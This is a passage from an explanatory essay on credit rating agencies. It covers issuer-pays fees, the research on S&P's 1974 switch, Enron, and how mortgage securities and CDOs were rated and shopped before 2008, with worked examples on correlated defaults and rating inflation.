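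The lack of scandals is only weak evidence, though. If an agency raised its grades slightly for paying clients, nobody could tell by looking at a single bond. Researchers would have to compare the agency's ratings of many bonds before and after it started charging issuers.

### What happened when S&P changed its fees

The two agencies began charging companies four years apart, so for a time only one of them charged the companies it rated. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

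| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Ratings of the same bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher on average |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference on average |

S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category after it began charging issuers, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the average issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. They compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, which lets them rule out that companies had become safer, since that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

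S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as issuers with weaker credit did. This is what one would expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

According to the *Time* article, Moody's had a reputation as the more conservative of the two agencies before the switch, but by the early 1970s, when it was the only one charging companies, its ratings were higher. The article's example was New York State's debt rather than corporate bonds, so this is only a hint that charging companies led to higher ratings.

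Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a more favorable explanation. An issuer that hires an agency has a contract and a continuing relationship with it, and the issuer's managers may share information they would not publish. An agency that learns good news this way should raise its rating. Bonsall also compared the agencies around the time they switched to charging issuers, but looked at whether their ratings had become more informative.

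The evidence suggests that they had. When an agency paid by issuers was more optimistic about a company than one paid by investors, the company tended to be more profitable later. When the two kinds of agency disagreed, bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a bond, also tended to be narrower. Dealers tend to narrow this gap when they are less worried that the other side knows something they don't. Agencies that switched also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those still paid by investors.

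The last result is hard to explain if the agencies were only selling undeserved grades, which should make ratings worse at predicting default. But better information doesn't fully explain why S&P's ratings rose on average, because private information is sometimes bad news and should have lowered some ratings as well as raising others. Possible explanations are that S&P had previously marked down companies it knew little about, or that managers shared mainly good news. The pattern across bonds is also ambiguous, because a weaker company may have more to explain to an analyst as well as more to gain from a better grade.

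Both effects could have happened at once. An agency that talks to managers could get better at ranking companies while grading all of them slightly too generously. Jiang and colleagues show that S&P's grades rose relative to Moody's when issuers began to pay, and Bonsall shows that the grades did not become less informative as a result. Neither study can establish how high the grades should have been.

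The SEC adopted its net capital rule in June 1975, in the middle of the period that Jiang and colleagues studied, which further complicates their results. In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) compared Moody's ratings in place just before the rule with those it issued in the three and a half years afterwards, and tracked both groups through 1987. Companies with the same grade were more likely to default if Moody's had rated them after the rule. They did not find this difference when they repeated the test with false dates for the rule.

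Behr and colleagues conclude that recognition had a larger effect than S&P's switch to charging issuers. However, they used only Moody's ratings, and Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970. Their study is good evidence that recognition weakened ratings, but it doesn't show much about what S&P did when it made that switch. If recognition made both agencies equally lenient, the gap between them would not have changed, so recognition would not explain why S&P caught up.

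### Investors want particular ratings too

Making investors pay again would remove the issuer's power over the agency, but investors are not neutral either. Mandel (2020), defending issuer-pays in *Credit Rating Agencies: Sending a Clear Signal*, points out that a fund about to buy a bond benefits from a cautious rating, which makes the bond cheaper and raises its yield. Once the fund owns the bond, it wants the agency to be slow to downgrade it, because a downgrade makes the portfolio look worse to customers and regulators.

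Rules based on ratings make this problem worse, because an inflated grade lets an insurer earn a high yield with a low capital charge. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an American agency that charged investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A high yield usually means investors see more risk, so these bonds are not obvious candidates for an upgrade. The finding fits Partnoy's view that the rules themselves create demand for inflated ratings, whoever pays for them.

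A subscription agency may also depend more on each client. Mandel notes that there are fewer large financial investors than bond issuers, and that these investors can often do their own analysis. If a few big funds provided most of an agency's income, it would be harder to argue that no single client was worth risking its reputation for.

Studies disagree about whether investor-paid or issuer-paid ratings are more accurate. Two earlier studies cited by Behr and colleagues favored investor-paid ratings. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. The difference between S&P and Fitch suggests that an agency's market position and standards matter as well as who pays.

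Subscriptions have another drawback when regulators rely on ratings. If only subscribers can see a bond's rating, other investors can't easily tell which rules apply to it. When issuers pay, the agency can publish the rating to everyone at once.

### Enron

Enron was a large, well-known company, and the major agencies rated its bonds investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in late 2001. According to the reputation defense, the agencies' concern for their reputations should have prevented such an error. At congressional hearings, members asked the agencies' executives why they had waited so long to downgrade Enron, and asked the SEC's staff why there were only three NRSROs and why these had not performed better. According to White, few people in Washington had previously known that the NRSRO system existed.

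It's less clear that the issuer-pays model caused the delay. Enron had hidden much of its debt, and a downgrade to junk could have caused its collapse by triggering demands for repayment. Enron wanted to avoid this, but so did many investors who already owned its bonds. An agency paid by those investors would have faced some of the same pressure to wait.

Enron damaged confidence in the agencies' judgment, but it gave issuers and investors little reason to switch agencies, because all the major ones had made the same mistake. Congress ordered the SEC to study the industry. According to Bush, the SEC concluded in early 2003 that issuers' influence had not led to significant conflicts of interest, because the agencies had policies to protect their independence.

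## How mortgage securities were rated, 2000–2007

While the SEC was studying the agencies' dealings with companies like Enron, the banks that turned pools of assets into securities were becoming more important customers. Structured finance, which covers RMBS, CDOs and other such securities, grew from 36% of S&P's rating revenue in 2002 to 49% in 2007, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011). The agencies rated these securities with statistical models, and the banks could redesign a security until it got the rating they wanted.

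### Rating a pool of home loans

Rating an RMBS began when the arranger sent the agency a proposal. Its main component was the loan tape, typically a spreadsheet that gave, for every mortgage in the pool, the loan's size and type, the location of the house, the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value). The arranger also proposed a set of tranches and described their credit enhancement, the features that would absorb losses before the higher tranches did. Most of this protection came from the lower tranches. The arranger could also design the deal so that homeowners' payments exceeded what the pool owed to investors, and use the surplus to cover some losses.

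An analyst then ran the loan data through a model, such as S&P's LEVELS. The model used records of past mortgages to estimate how likely each loan was to end in foreclosure and the loss if it did, and combined the results for the whole pool. In one of Moody's examples, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten percentage points increased the expected loss from 2.96% of the pool to 4.76%.

The pool's expected loss is not enough to rate the senior tranche, because its investors lose money only when the pool's losses are far above average. Moody's therefore also estimated how much losses could vary. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a report by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, explains the method. For each possible loss to the pool, Moody's calculated how much would reach a given tranche after the protection below it had run out.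 It multiplied each amount by its probability and added up the results to get the tranche's expected loss. Each grade had a limit on expected loss, which over five years was 0.0016% for Aaa, or $16 on a $1 million bond, and 0.605% for Baa1, or $6,050.

Suppose the senior tranche is the top $80 million of a $100 million pool. The pool has a one in 10,000 chance of losing $25 million over five years, and otherwise loses less than $20 million. The senior investors then have a one in 10,000 chance of losing $5 million, so their expected loss is $500, or about 0.0006% of their investment, which is low enough for an Aaa rating. If the chance is really one in 1,000, the expected loss is about 0.006% and the rating should be only Aa1. To assign the right rating, the analyst has to tell these two probabilities apart using a few decades of mortgage records that contain very few severe housing slumps.

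S&P based its ratings on the probability of default and Moody's on the expected loss, but both calculated how much protection each grade needed. If an AAA tranche needed protection against losses of up to 30% of the pool, the top 70% could be rated AAA.

The analyst compared this figure with the arranger's proposal. Suppose the arranger of a $1 billion deal proposed 20% protection for the AAA tranche, but the model's result was 22%. The arranger could cut the tranche from $800 million to $780 million, add other protection or change the loans in the pool, and the analyst could rerun the model. Arrangers wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because it paid the lowest interest. The Senate subcommittee found that bankers and analysts often negotiated over how particular features of a deal would affect its ratings.

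The analyst also checked that the homeowners' payments would cover the interest promised to each tranche, and reviewed the deal's legal structure. A committee of other analysts and managers then voted on the recommended ratings. The arranger could appeal, and the agency published the ratings only after the issuer accepted them, which let arrangers shop among agencies. The process usually took several weeks. At the height of the market, S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate the tranches of an RMBS, and another $5,000 to $50,000 to monitor them.

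### Rating a CDO

The lower tranches of an RMBS could be hard to sell, so bankers built CDOs to buy them. *The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference, "So we created the investor." The commission's staff break down a typical RMBS and a typical CDO built from BBB tranches as follows.

| Part of the security | RMBS | CDO built from BBB tranches of RMBS |
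|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 76% |
| AA and A | 15% | 14% |
| BBB | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest tranches | 2% | 4% |

A CDO went through the same rating stages as an RMBS, but the analyst started from the ratings of the RMBS tranches instead of a loan tape. Moody's and S&P both used models that took each tranche's default probability from its existing rating. Neither model included a new analysis of the mortgages, so any error in an RMBS rating carried over into the CDO's rating.

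To estimate the CDO's losses, the analyst simulated its future many times. In each run, the computer drew a random number for every security in the pool, and a security defaulted if its number fell below a threshold based on its rating. The numbers were correlated, so a low number for one security made low numbers for the others more likely. The analyst set the strength of this correlation partly from historical data and partly by assumption. The simulations showed how often losses would reach each tranche, and Moody's gave the tranche the highest grade whose limit it met, unless the committee decided otherwise. S&P generally charged between $30,000 and $750,000 to rate a CDO.

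Moody's sometimes rated a CDO before its manager had finished buying the assets. In those cases, it modeled a pool of identical bonds, using the average rating, recovery rate and lifetime that the manager had promised to maintain.

In the typical deals, the safety of the CDO's AAA securities depended heavily on the mortgage pools performing differently from one another. The BBB tranche of each RMBS starts losing money once its pool has lost 2%, and is worthless at 5%. Ignoring any surplus interest, if all the pools behind the CDO lose the same percentage, the CDO's AAA investors start losing money when the pools have lost about 2.7%, because the BBB tranches have by then lost 24% of their value. At 5%, the CDO's AAA investors have lost everything. The AAA investors in the original RMBS, whose securities have the same grade, lose nothing until the pools have lost 20%.

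The AAA rating on a CDO relied on diversification. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one of its mortgage securities went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

### The arithmetic of correlated defaults

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use a two-loan example to show how correlation affects a tranche. Two $1 loans each have a 10% chance of default and pay nothing if they default. An arranger pools them and sells a $1 senior tranche and a $1 junior tranche.

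The senior tranche fails only if both loans default. If the defaults are independent, the probability is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the senior tranche is much safer than either loan. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is as risky as either loan. In general, the probability that both loans default is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each loan's default probability and ρ is the correlation between defaults. With a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8%.

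The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, which happens 19% of the time if the loans are independent. Suppose a CDO buys the junior tranches of two such pools and divides them into its own senior and junior tranches. If the pools are independent, the CDO's senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time (19% × 19%). The arranger has used only the riskiest pieces to make a security that looks safer than the original loans.

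The table shows what happens if the loans turn out to be twice as risky as expected.

| Probability of failure | Loans default 10% of the time | Loans default 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche, independent loans | 1% | 4% |
| Senior tranche, correlation of 0.2 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Senior tranche, loans always default together | 10% | 20% |
| Junior tranche, independent loans | 19% | 36% |
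| CDO senior tranche, all loans independent | 3.6% | 13% |

At the higher default rate, the CDO's senior tranche fails 13% of the time, which is more often than the individual loans were expected to default. Correlation between the loans can have a similar effect. If all four always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time even when the estimate for each loan is right.

Coval and colleagues then simulated a more realistic deal. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors would recover half its value if it did. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and none between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche bore the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine (middle) tranche bore the next 6%, and a senior tranche bore the rest. The mezzanine tranches qualified for BBB-, the lowest investment grade. When the economists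 put all 40 of them into a new CDO and divided it at the same points, the top 94% qualified for AAA.

They then changed the assumptions and worked out the ratings again. The table leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Original rating | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.6 | 7.5% of bonds default | 10% default | 12.5% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, original pools | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
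| Mezzanine, original pools | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| Senior, CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |
| Mezzanine, CDO | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |

The CDO's mezzanine tranche was AAA under the original assumptions, but raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 10% halved its expected payoff. The same change reduced the expected payoff of the original pools' senior tranche by only 0.01%, although its grade fell to A. The top grades cover such a narrow range of risk that a security can drop several notches without becoming likely to lose much money. Downgrades alone are therefore a poor measure of how badly investors in ordinary RMBS were misled. The same errors in estimating default risk could wipe out an investment in CDOs.

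The simulated bonds do not match any particular market, so these figures are only illustrations. The simulation also assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which makes CDOs look safer than they were. Real mortgage pools all depended on the American housing market.

Coval and colleagues also argue that the yields on senior CDO tranches were far too low for the risk that they would fail in a recession. This argument would apply even if the agencies had estimated every default probability correctly. Pooling averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so what remains is mostly the risk of a general slump. Senior tranches therefore tend to fail when investors' other assets are also losing value. A catastrophe bond, which pays unless there is a natural disaster such as a hurricane, could have the same default probability and rating, but its failure would have little to do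 with the economy, so investors should want a higher yield on the senior tranche. Coval and colleagues add that rating these tranches on the same scale as corporate bonds may have attracted investors who did not understand the difference.

### What the models assumed

House prices mattered most in the calculation because when they fall, more homeowners default, the defaults tend to happen together, and the lender recovers less from each house. When prices rise, a homeowner who cannot keep up the payments can often sell the house or refinance the loan instead. In 2003 Moody's introduced a model called M3, which simulated each loan under 1,250 economic scenarios. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, house prices in these scenarios rose by an average of about 4% a year.

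Moody's first used M3 for very large mortgages and for loans to borrowers with good credit scores but incomplete paperwork. It didn't use a version for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor or short credit histories) until late 2006. Before that, it rated subprime pools with an older method that adjusted each loan's estimated risk according to the outlook for the local housing market. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a separate subsidiary, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression. Moody's could therefore have considered a national decline, even if the past data in its rating models contained none.

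The agencies had less experience with correlation than with any other part of the problem. An analyst can rate a single company without knowing which other companies would fail at the same time, but rating a pool of mortgages requires estimating how likely the loans are to default together. Many pools contained loans from the same regions and years. The Senate subcommittee's report concluded that both Moody's and S&P used inadequate correlation assumptions.

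The agencies had little historical data on the kinds of loans they were rating. Annual subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of new mortgages. Over the same decade, borrowers' average credit quality declined by several measures. Much of the data behind Moody's older method came from sources such as mortgage insurers and the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose lending standards subprime borrowers did not meet. The performance of existing securities gave little warning. In September 2007, S&P told Congress that only 0.04% of the residential mortgage-backed securities it had originally rated AAA, and 1.09% of those it had rated BBB, had defaulted. But many of these securities were new, and house prices had risen for most of the period.

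S&P could have used more recent data. Frank Raiter, a former head of its RMBS group, told the Senate subcommittee that senior managers had no interest in paying to update the model with new loan records. S&P often had 92% or more of the RMBS market, and he said "improving the model would not add to S&P's revenues". This is one former manager's account, but the incentive he describes was real. A better model would have cost money, and it would have annoyed the arrangers if it had shown that AAA tranches needed more protection.

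Finally, the models depended on the arranger's loan tape for information about each borrower. A growing number of subprime borrowers provided little or no documentation of their income or assets. Moody's allowed for this by requiring more protection for such loans. However, the agencies did not normally check the tape against the loan files, so their analysts could not correct for a false income or an inflated house value recorded on it.

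The lender's reputation could have partly substituted for these checks. Moody's older method adjusted for the quality of the lender, but the Senate subcommittee reports that Moody's added this kind of analysis to the M3 process only in December 2006. S&P began to require it in November 2008.

These errors all made the ratings too high. Defaults were more common and more correlated than the agencies expected, and lenders recovered less from each one. CDOs then magnified the combined error.

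### A security designed to get a rating

A company that wants a better rating usually has to become safer or persuade the analysts that it already is. An arranger could instead adjust the deal to suit the agency's model, using the criteria that the agencies published and the software they offered for rating CDOs.

Suppose the model gives two mortgages the same score, but one pays higher interest because the lender knows about a risk the model omits. An arranger who only has to meet the model's requirements will prefer that mortgage, since it earns more without requiring extra protection. Repeated over thousands of loans, this choice fills pools with the risks the model misses. A model that was accurate for past loans could then become inaccurate because arrangers used it to choose new ones. But publishing the criteria also let investors see how an agency reached its ratings.

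The CDO manager Wing Chau told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that his work was to create structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy. He said he relied on the ratings when he chose mortgage securities. This affected the whole market because CDO managers came to buy virtually all the BBB tranches of RMBS. In the 1990s, insurance companies had bought many mortgage securities, and the bond insurers that guaranteed such securities had analyzed the loans themselves. CDO managers were willing to pay more, and the traditional buyers left. At least half of the below-AAA tranches of one CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, then went into other CDOs.

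With fewer buyers examining the loans, the agencies' criteria had more influence over lending. In April 2008 *The New York Times* argued that Moody's and S&P had in practice set the standards for which loans Wall Street could repackage, and ultimately which borrowers could get a mortgage. But some large firms used their own models, including the insurer AIG, which relied on one when it sold protection against losses on CDOs. Banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept some of the supposedly safest tranches, and their heavy losses suggest that at least some of the people selling these securities also believed they were safe.

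The business was also much more concentrated than corporate ratings. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were the leading arrangers of CDOs. An arranger that brought an agency 20 CDOs a year at $500,000 each would generate $10 million in annual fees, more than the damage to the agency's reputation in the earlier example based on Smith and Walter's figures.

### Volumes and revenue

The number of mortgage deals grew quickly after 2002. Each deal contained several tranches, and the agency rated each one separately. The table uses figures that the agencies gave the SEC.

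| | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| RMBS deals rated by S&P | About 700 | More than 1,600 |
| RMBS deals rated by Moody's | About 540 | More than 1,200 |
| Mortgage-related CDOs rated by S&P | 34 | More than 340 |
| CDOs rated by Moody's | 45 | More than 360 |
| S&P's revenue from these ratings | $64 million | $265 million |
| Moody's revenue from these ratings | $61 million, without CDOs | $260 million |

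Moody's CDO revenue for 2002 was not readily available, so the last row overstates its growth. S&P's figures work out to about $137,000 per deal in 2006, consistent with its fee schedule.

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs. It gave Aaa to 90% of the RMBS and 84% of the CDOs by value, but to only 59% and 38% by number of tranches, because the Aaa tranches were much larger than the others. Fitch estimated in 2007 that about 60% of structured products worldwide were AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. Tranches are meant to concentrate losses in a small part of the pool, so a high share of AAA ratings can be justified if the tranches below them provide enough protection.

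By 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The combined revenue of the three large agencies rose from nearly $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007.

Some rating teams were thinly staffed. Moody's had about 25 analysts rating RMBS in 2007. If it had the same number in 2006, each handled about 48 deals that year, or nearly one a week. S&P had about 90 RMBS analysts, which works out to around 18 deals each. SEC examiners later found that some agencies appeared to have struggled with the growth in the number and complexity of deals. The agencies could have afforded to hire more people, as their operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007.

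## Rating shopping and competition for issuers before 2008

The arranger of a mortgage security could find out roughly how several agencies would rate it before deciding which to hire. The law professor John Coffee told Congress in 2008 that an agency charged one fee to explain its model and indicate the likely rating, and a second to deliver the rating if the client still wanted it (quoted in Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit rating industry*). An SEC report from the same year found that an agency typically got paid only if it issued the rating (cited in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, *The Credit Ratings Game*). The two accounts differ on whether the preliminary opinion was free, but in both an agency earned more if the arranger liked that opinion.

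Rating shopping is the practice of getting opinions from several agencies and buying only the most favorable. Suppose the arranger of a $1 billion RMBS consults three agencies about how much protection the AAA tranche needs.

| Agency | Protection required | Largest possible AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $800 million |
| B | 22% | $780 million |
| C | 24% | $760 million |

The arranger hires Agency A. If its investors want two ratings, it hires A and B and provides the 22% protection that B requires. Either way, Agency C publishes nothing, and investors never learn that its analysts wanted more protection. All three agencies would have rated some version of the top tranche AAA, so rating shopping in structured finance often produces a larger AAA tranche instead of a higher rating.

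Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired. An agency could publish an unsolicited rating, one nobody had paid for, but Bolton and colleagues describe these as extremely rare. An arranger could also use the agencies' published criteria to predict their ratings and avoid the strictest agency without contacting it. Even a complete list of preliminary opinions would not have revealed this kind of shopping.

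### Why the best of several honest opinions is too high

Shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's opinion equals the correct rating plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch, so about two-thirds of opinions fall within one notch of the correct rating. (This ignores that real ratings come in whole notches.) The higher of two opinions is then too high on average, even though each opinion alone is right on average.

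The higher of any two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Here the average of the two opinions is unbiased, so the bias of the higher one is half the average gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 notches and an average size of √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13 notches, so the bias is about 0.56 notches. For the best of three opinions, the bias is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches.

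| Opinions the issuer gets | Average inflation, errors of one notch | Average inflation, errors of three notches | Chance that the best one is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 1.69 notches | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 2.54 notches | 87.5% |

The inflation grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If the typical error is three notches, a security that deserves BB+, the top junk grade, will on average be rated between BBB and BBB+ after its issuer consults three agencies. Shopping inflates the ratings of complex securities more because agencies disagree more about them.

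Extra opinions should help investors. If an issuer that got two opinions had to publish both, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.71 notches instead of one. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract 0.85 notches from the published rating, but investors usually don't know how many agencies the issuer consulted.

Requiring two ratings reduces the problem. An issuer that must publish two of its three opinions will drop the lowest, and the average of the other two is too high by only 0.42 notches. The lower of those two is the middle opinion, which is right on average. The SEC's 1975 capital rule required two investment-grade ratings, so it in effect relied on the second-highest opinion. The 1984 law on mortgage securities required only one.

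The calculation also assumes the agencies make independent mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8 and errors of one notch, the best of three opinions is too high by only 0.38 notches. The agencies' errors on mortgage securities were far from independent. Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, according to Jeon and Lovo, and Moody's and S&P were also too optimistic about housing. Shopping takes advantage of disagreement between agencies, so it cannot explain a mistake they all made.

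### Complexity as the trigger

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet agencies upgraded more securities than they downgraded until shortly before the crisis. An explanation based on rating shopping has to account for this delay. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that the growing complexity of the securities was the trigger.

In their model, every agency produces an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer can look at several forecasts and publish only the most favorable before selling the asset, and some investors do not allow for this selection. The issuer gains little from getting another forecast for a simple asset, because the agencies' forecasts are nearly the same, but forecasts for a complex asset differ enough to make shopping worthwhile.

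Suppose each extra notch saves an issuer $100,000 in interest and a second opinion costs $80,000. If ratings are typically off by one notch, a second opinion saves the issuer $56,000 on average, so the issuer doesn't buy it. If ratings are typically off by three notches, it saves $169,000 on average, so the issuer buys it. Published ratings then become inflated, even though the agencies are as honest as before and issuers are no greedier.

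More competition among agencies makes rating shopping worse, because each new agency gives issuers another chance of getting a rating that is mistakenly too high. This weakens the reformers' case for having the SEC recognize more agencies, at least where issuers choose which ratings to publish.

The model fits the timing well, since the CDO market grew quickly just before the failures. But it assumes that agencies never change their opinions to win business, so it can't show how much of the inflation came from shopping and how much came from agencies changing their opinions.

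### When an agency changes its own standards

Rating catering occurs when an agency loosens its own standards to win or keep an issuer's business. In the $1 billion RMBS example, Agency C would be catering if it reduced its requirement from 24% to 20% to stop losing deals. Its rating would then mislead investors even if they could see all three agencies' opinions.

The arrangers of mortgage securities were in a good position to demand this. In a sample of subprime RMBS deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. For CDOs built from such securities, 11 arrangers accounted for 92% of the deals. The agencies had list prices, but Bolton and colleagues note that the agencies might renegotiate these prices with regular customers, which gave a large arranger more influence.

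If arrangers keep choosing the most lenient agency, it gains business and the strict ones shrink, so the average standard in the market falls even if no agency has changed its criteria. Shopping can also lead to catering, in which agencies loosen their standards in response to competition. The managers of a strict agency will notice the lost deals and may sincerely conclude that their model is too conservative. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a change of view from a deliberate decision to sell better grades.

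### Trusting investors and booms

Bolton and colleagues include both problems in one model. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default. An agency receives private evidence about which kind it is, and this evidence is right with a known probability. The agency then offers the issuer a report, which need not match the evidence. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the report, and no issuer will pay for a bad one.

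Some investors in the model are sophisticated and understand these incentives, while others are trusting and take a published rating at face value. The trusting investors may have little reason to question a rating. They might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out, or who work under rules that require a good rating.

An agency that gives a bad investment a good rating risks its future business. If the investment defaults, the model assumes that investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, and that they ignore the ratings of an agency that lied. The agency therefore compares the fee with its expected loss, and inflates the rating if

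fee > e × p × R,

where e is the probability that its evidence is right, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the value of its future business.

Suppose the fee is $500,000, the evidence is right 90% of the time, and bad investments default 10% of the time. The chance of getting caught is 9%, so the agency will stay honest if its future business is worth more than about $5.6 million. If a boom reduces the default rate to 1%, the chance of getting caught falls to 0.9%, and the agency will stay honest only if that business is worth more than about $56 million. A bad rating may therefore go undetected for years during a housing boom.

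In the model, booms also make more investors trusting, because investors are less inclined to check what they buy when few investments are failing. A good rating then brings the issuer more money, and the agency can charge more for it. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also find that ratings become less accurate in booms, using a different model in which the value of a reputation changes with economic conditions. Their model also accounts for competition for analysts, who have better offers elsewhere when finance is thriving.

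Trusting investors can be worse informed with two rating agencies than with one, even if both agencies are honest. Suppose each agency's evidence is right 80% of the time. With one agency, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good report. With two, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one. If one report is good and the other bad, they cancel out, and the investment has a 50% chance of being good. But the issuer publishes only the good report, so trusting investors believe the chance is 80%.

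Bolton and colleagues conclude that an honest monopoly serves the market better than two honest competitors. If the monopoly inflates its ratings and the competitors do not, competition is better, because false ratings do more harm than shopping. But in a two-period version of the model, where the agencies' future profits determine what their reputations are worth, the monopoly and the competitors inflate their ratings under the same conditions, so the monopoly always serves the market better.

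This surprising conclusion depends on the assumption that enough investors trust ratings, because nobody gains from shopping if all investors see through it. The model also leaves out the usual complaints about monopolies, such as their lack of interest in improving their methods. S&P's reluctance to pay for a better mortgage model when it already had more than 90% of the market suggests that this omission is serious.

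In a further version of the model, an issuer that receives a bad report can restructure the investment into tranches, reducing the risk of the senior tranche just enough to earn the good rating. Trusting investors then overpay for an asset that barely qualifies. Bolton and colleagues conclude that tranching is pure waste, but this follows partly from assuming that all investors are trusting and that tranching has no other benefit. Still, the incentive to stop at the threshold seems realistic, and it doesn't require the agency to be dishonest.

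In the model, shopping and catering also need different remedies. If issuers pay in advance, regardless of the rating, an agency has no reason to cater to them, but issuers can still suppress ratings they dislike. Requiring agencies to publish every rating prevents shopping, at least openly. The two rules together produce the best result in the model. However, an agency that has already been paid may do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that a regulator might also have to oversee its methods.

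### When reputation is not enough

Smith and Walter defended the issuer-pays model by arguing that an agency with an excellent reputation was the least likely to sell a flattering rating because it had the most to lose. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an agency that depends heavily on rating complex products.

Their model has one agency, which is either committed and always tells the truth, or opportunistic and chooses whichever rating brings it the most profit over time. Investors cannot tell which type it is, so they judge it by its record. A better record lets the agency charge more for a good rating. It earns nothing from a bad rating, because the project then does not go ahead.

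An opportunistic agency therefore has a reason to be honest at first, so that investors come to believe it is committed to honest ratings. Once they do, it can charge high fees for good ratings, which makes inflating them more profitable, so a good record is weak evidence that the next rating will be sound.

Income from other work can prevent this, because an agency that gets caught may lose that income too. Suppose lax ratings would double what an agency earns from complex products but give it a 5% chance each year of getting caught and losing ten years of profits from its whole business. The table shows the choice for two agencies that would each make $100 million a year by being honest.

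| Honest profit from ordinary ratings | Honest profit from complex products | One-year gain from lax ratings | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $60 million | $50 million |

Only the first agency should stay honest. The threshold in this example, half of the agency's profits, depends entirely on the made-up figures. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, an agency that gets most of its income from complex products is lax some of the time, and always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

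Structured finance made up a growing share of S&P's rating revenue before 2008, so the agencies were moving toward the threshold. Nobody can say whether they had crossed it, because it depends on how likely they thought they were to get caught and how much they valued later profits. The protection that ordinary ratings provided may also have been weaker than the model implies, because rules tied many investors to the recognized agencies.

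An agency also has a reputation with issuers, who may value leniency. Jeon and Lovo describe several models in which an agency compromises between investors who want accuracy and issuers who want good grades. In another model, a new agency has limited time to establish itself, and its need to survive is too urgent for it to credibly promise honest ratings. Recognizing more agencies could therefore add competitors with less reason to be careful than the established ones.

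Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley built a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Issuers can still hide unfavorable ratings, which causes some distortion, but Cole and Cooley blame regulators' reliance on ratings more.

### When rules reward the label

The models of rating shopping and trusting investors depend on someone believing an inflated rating. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows that ratings can become inflated even if nobody believes them. In its model, investors value a high rating both for its information and for the better regulatory treatment it brings. The agency must spend money to find out which issuers are good, and it sets its standards with both sources of value in mind.

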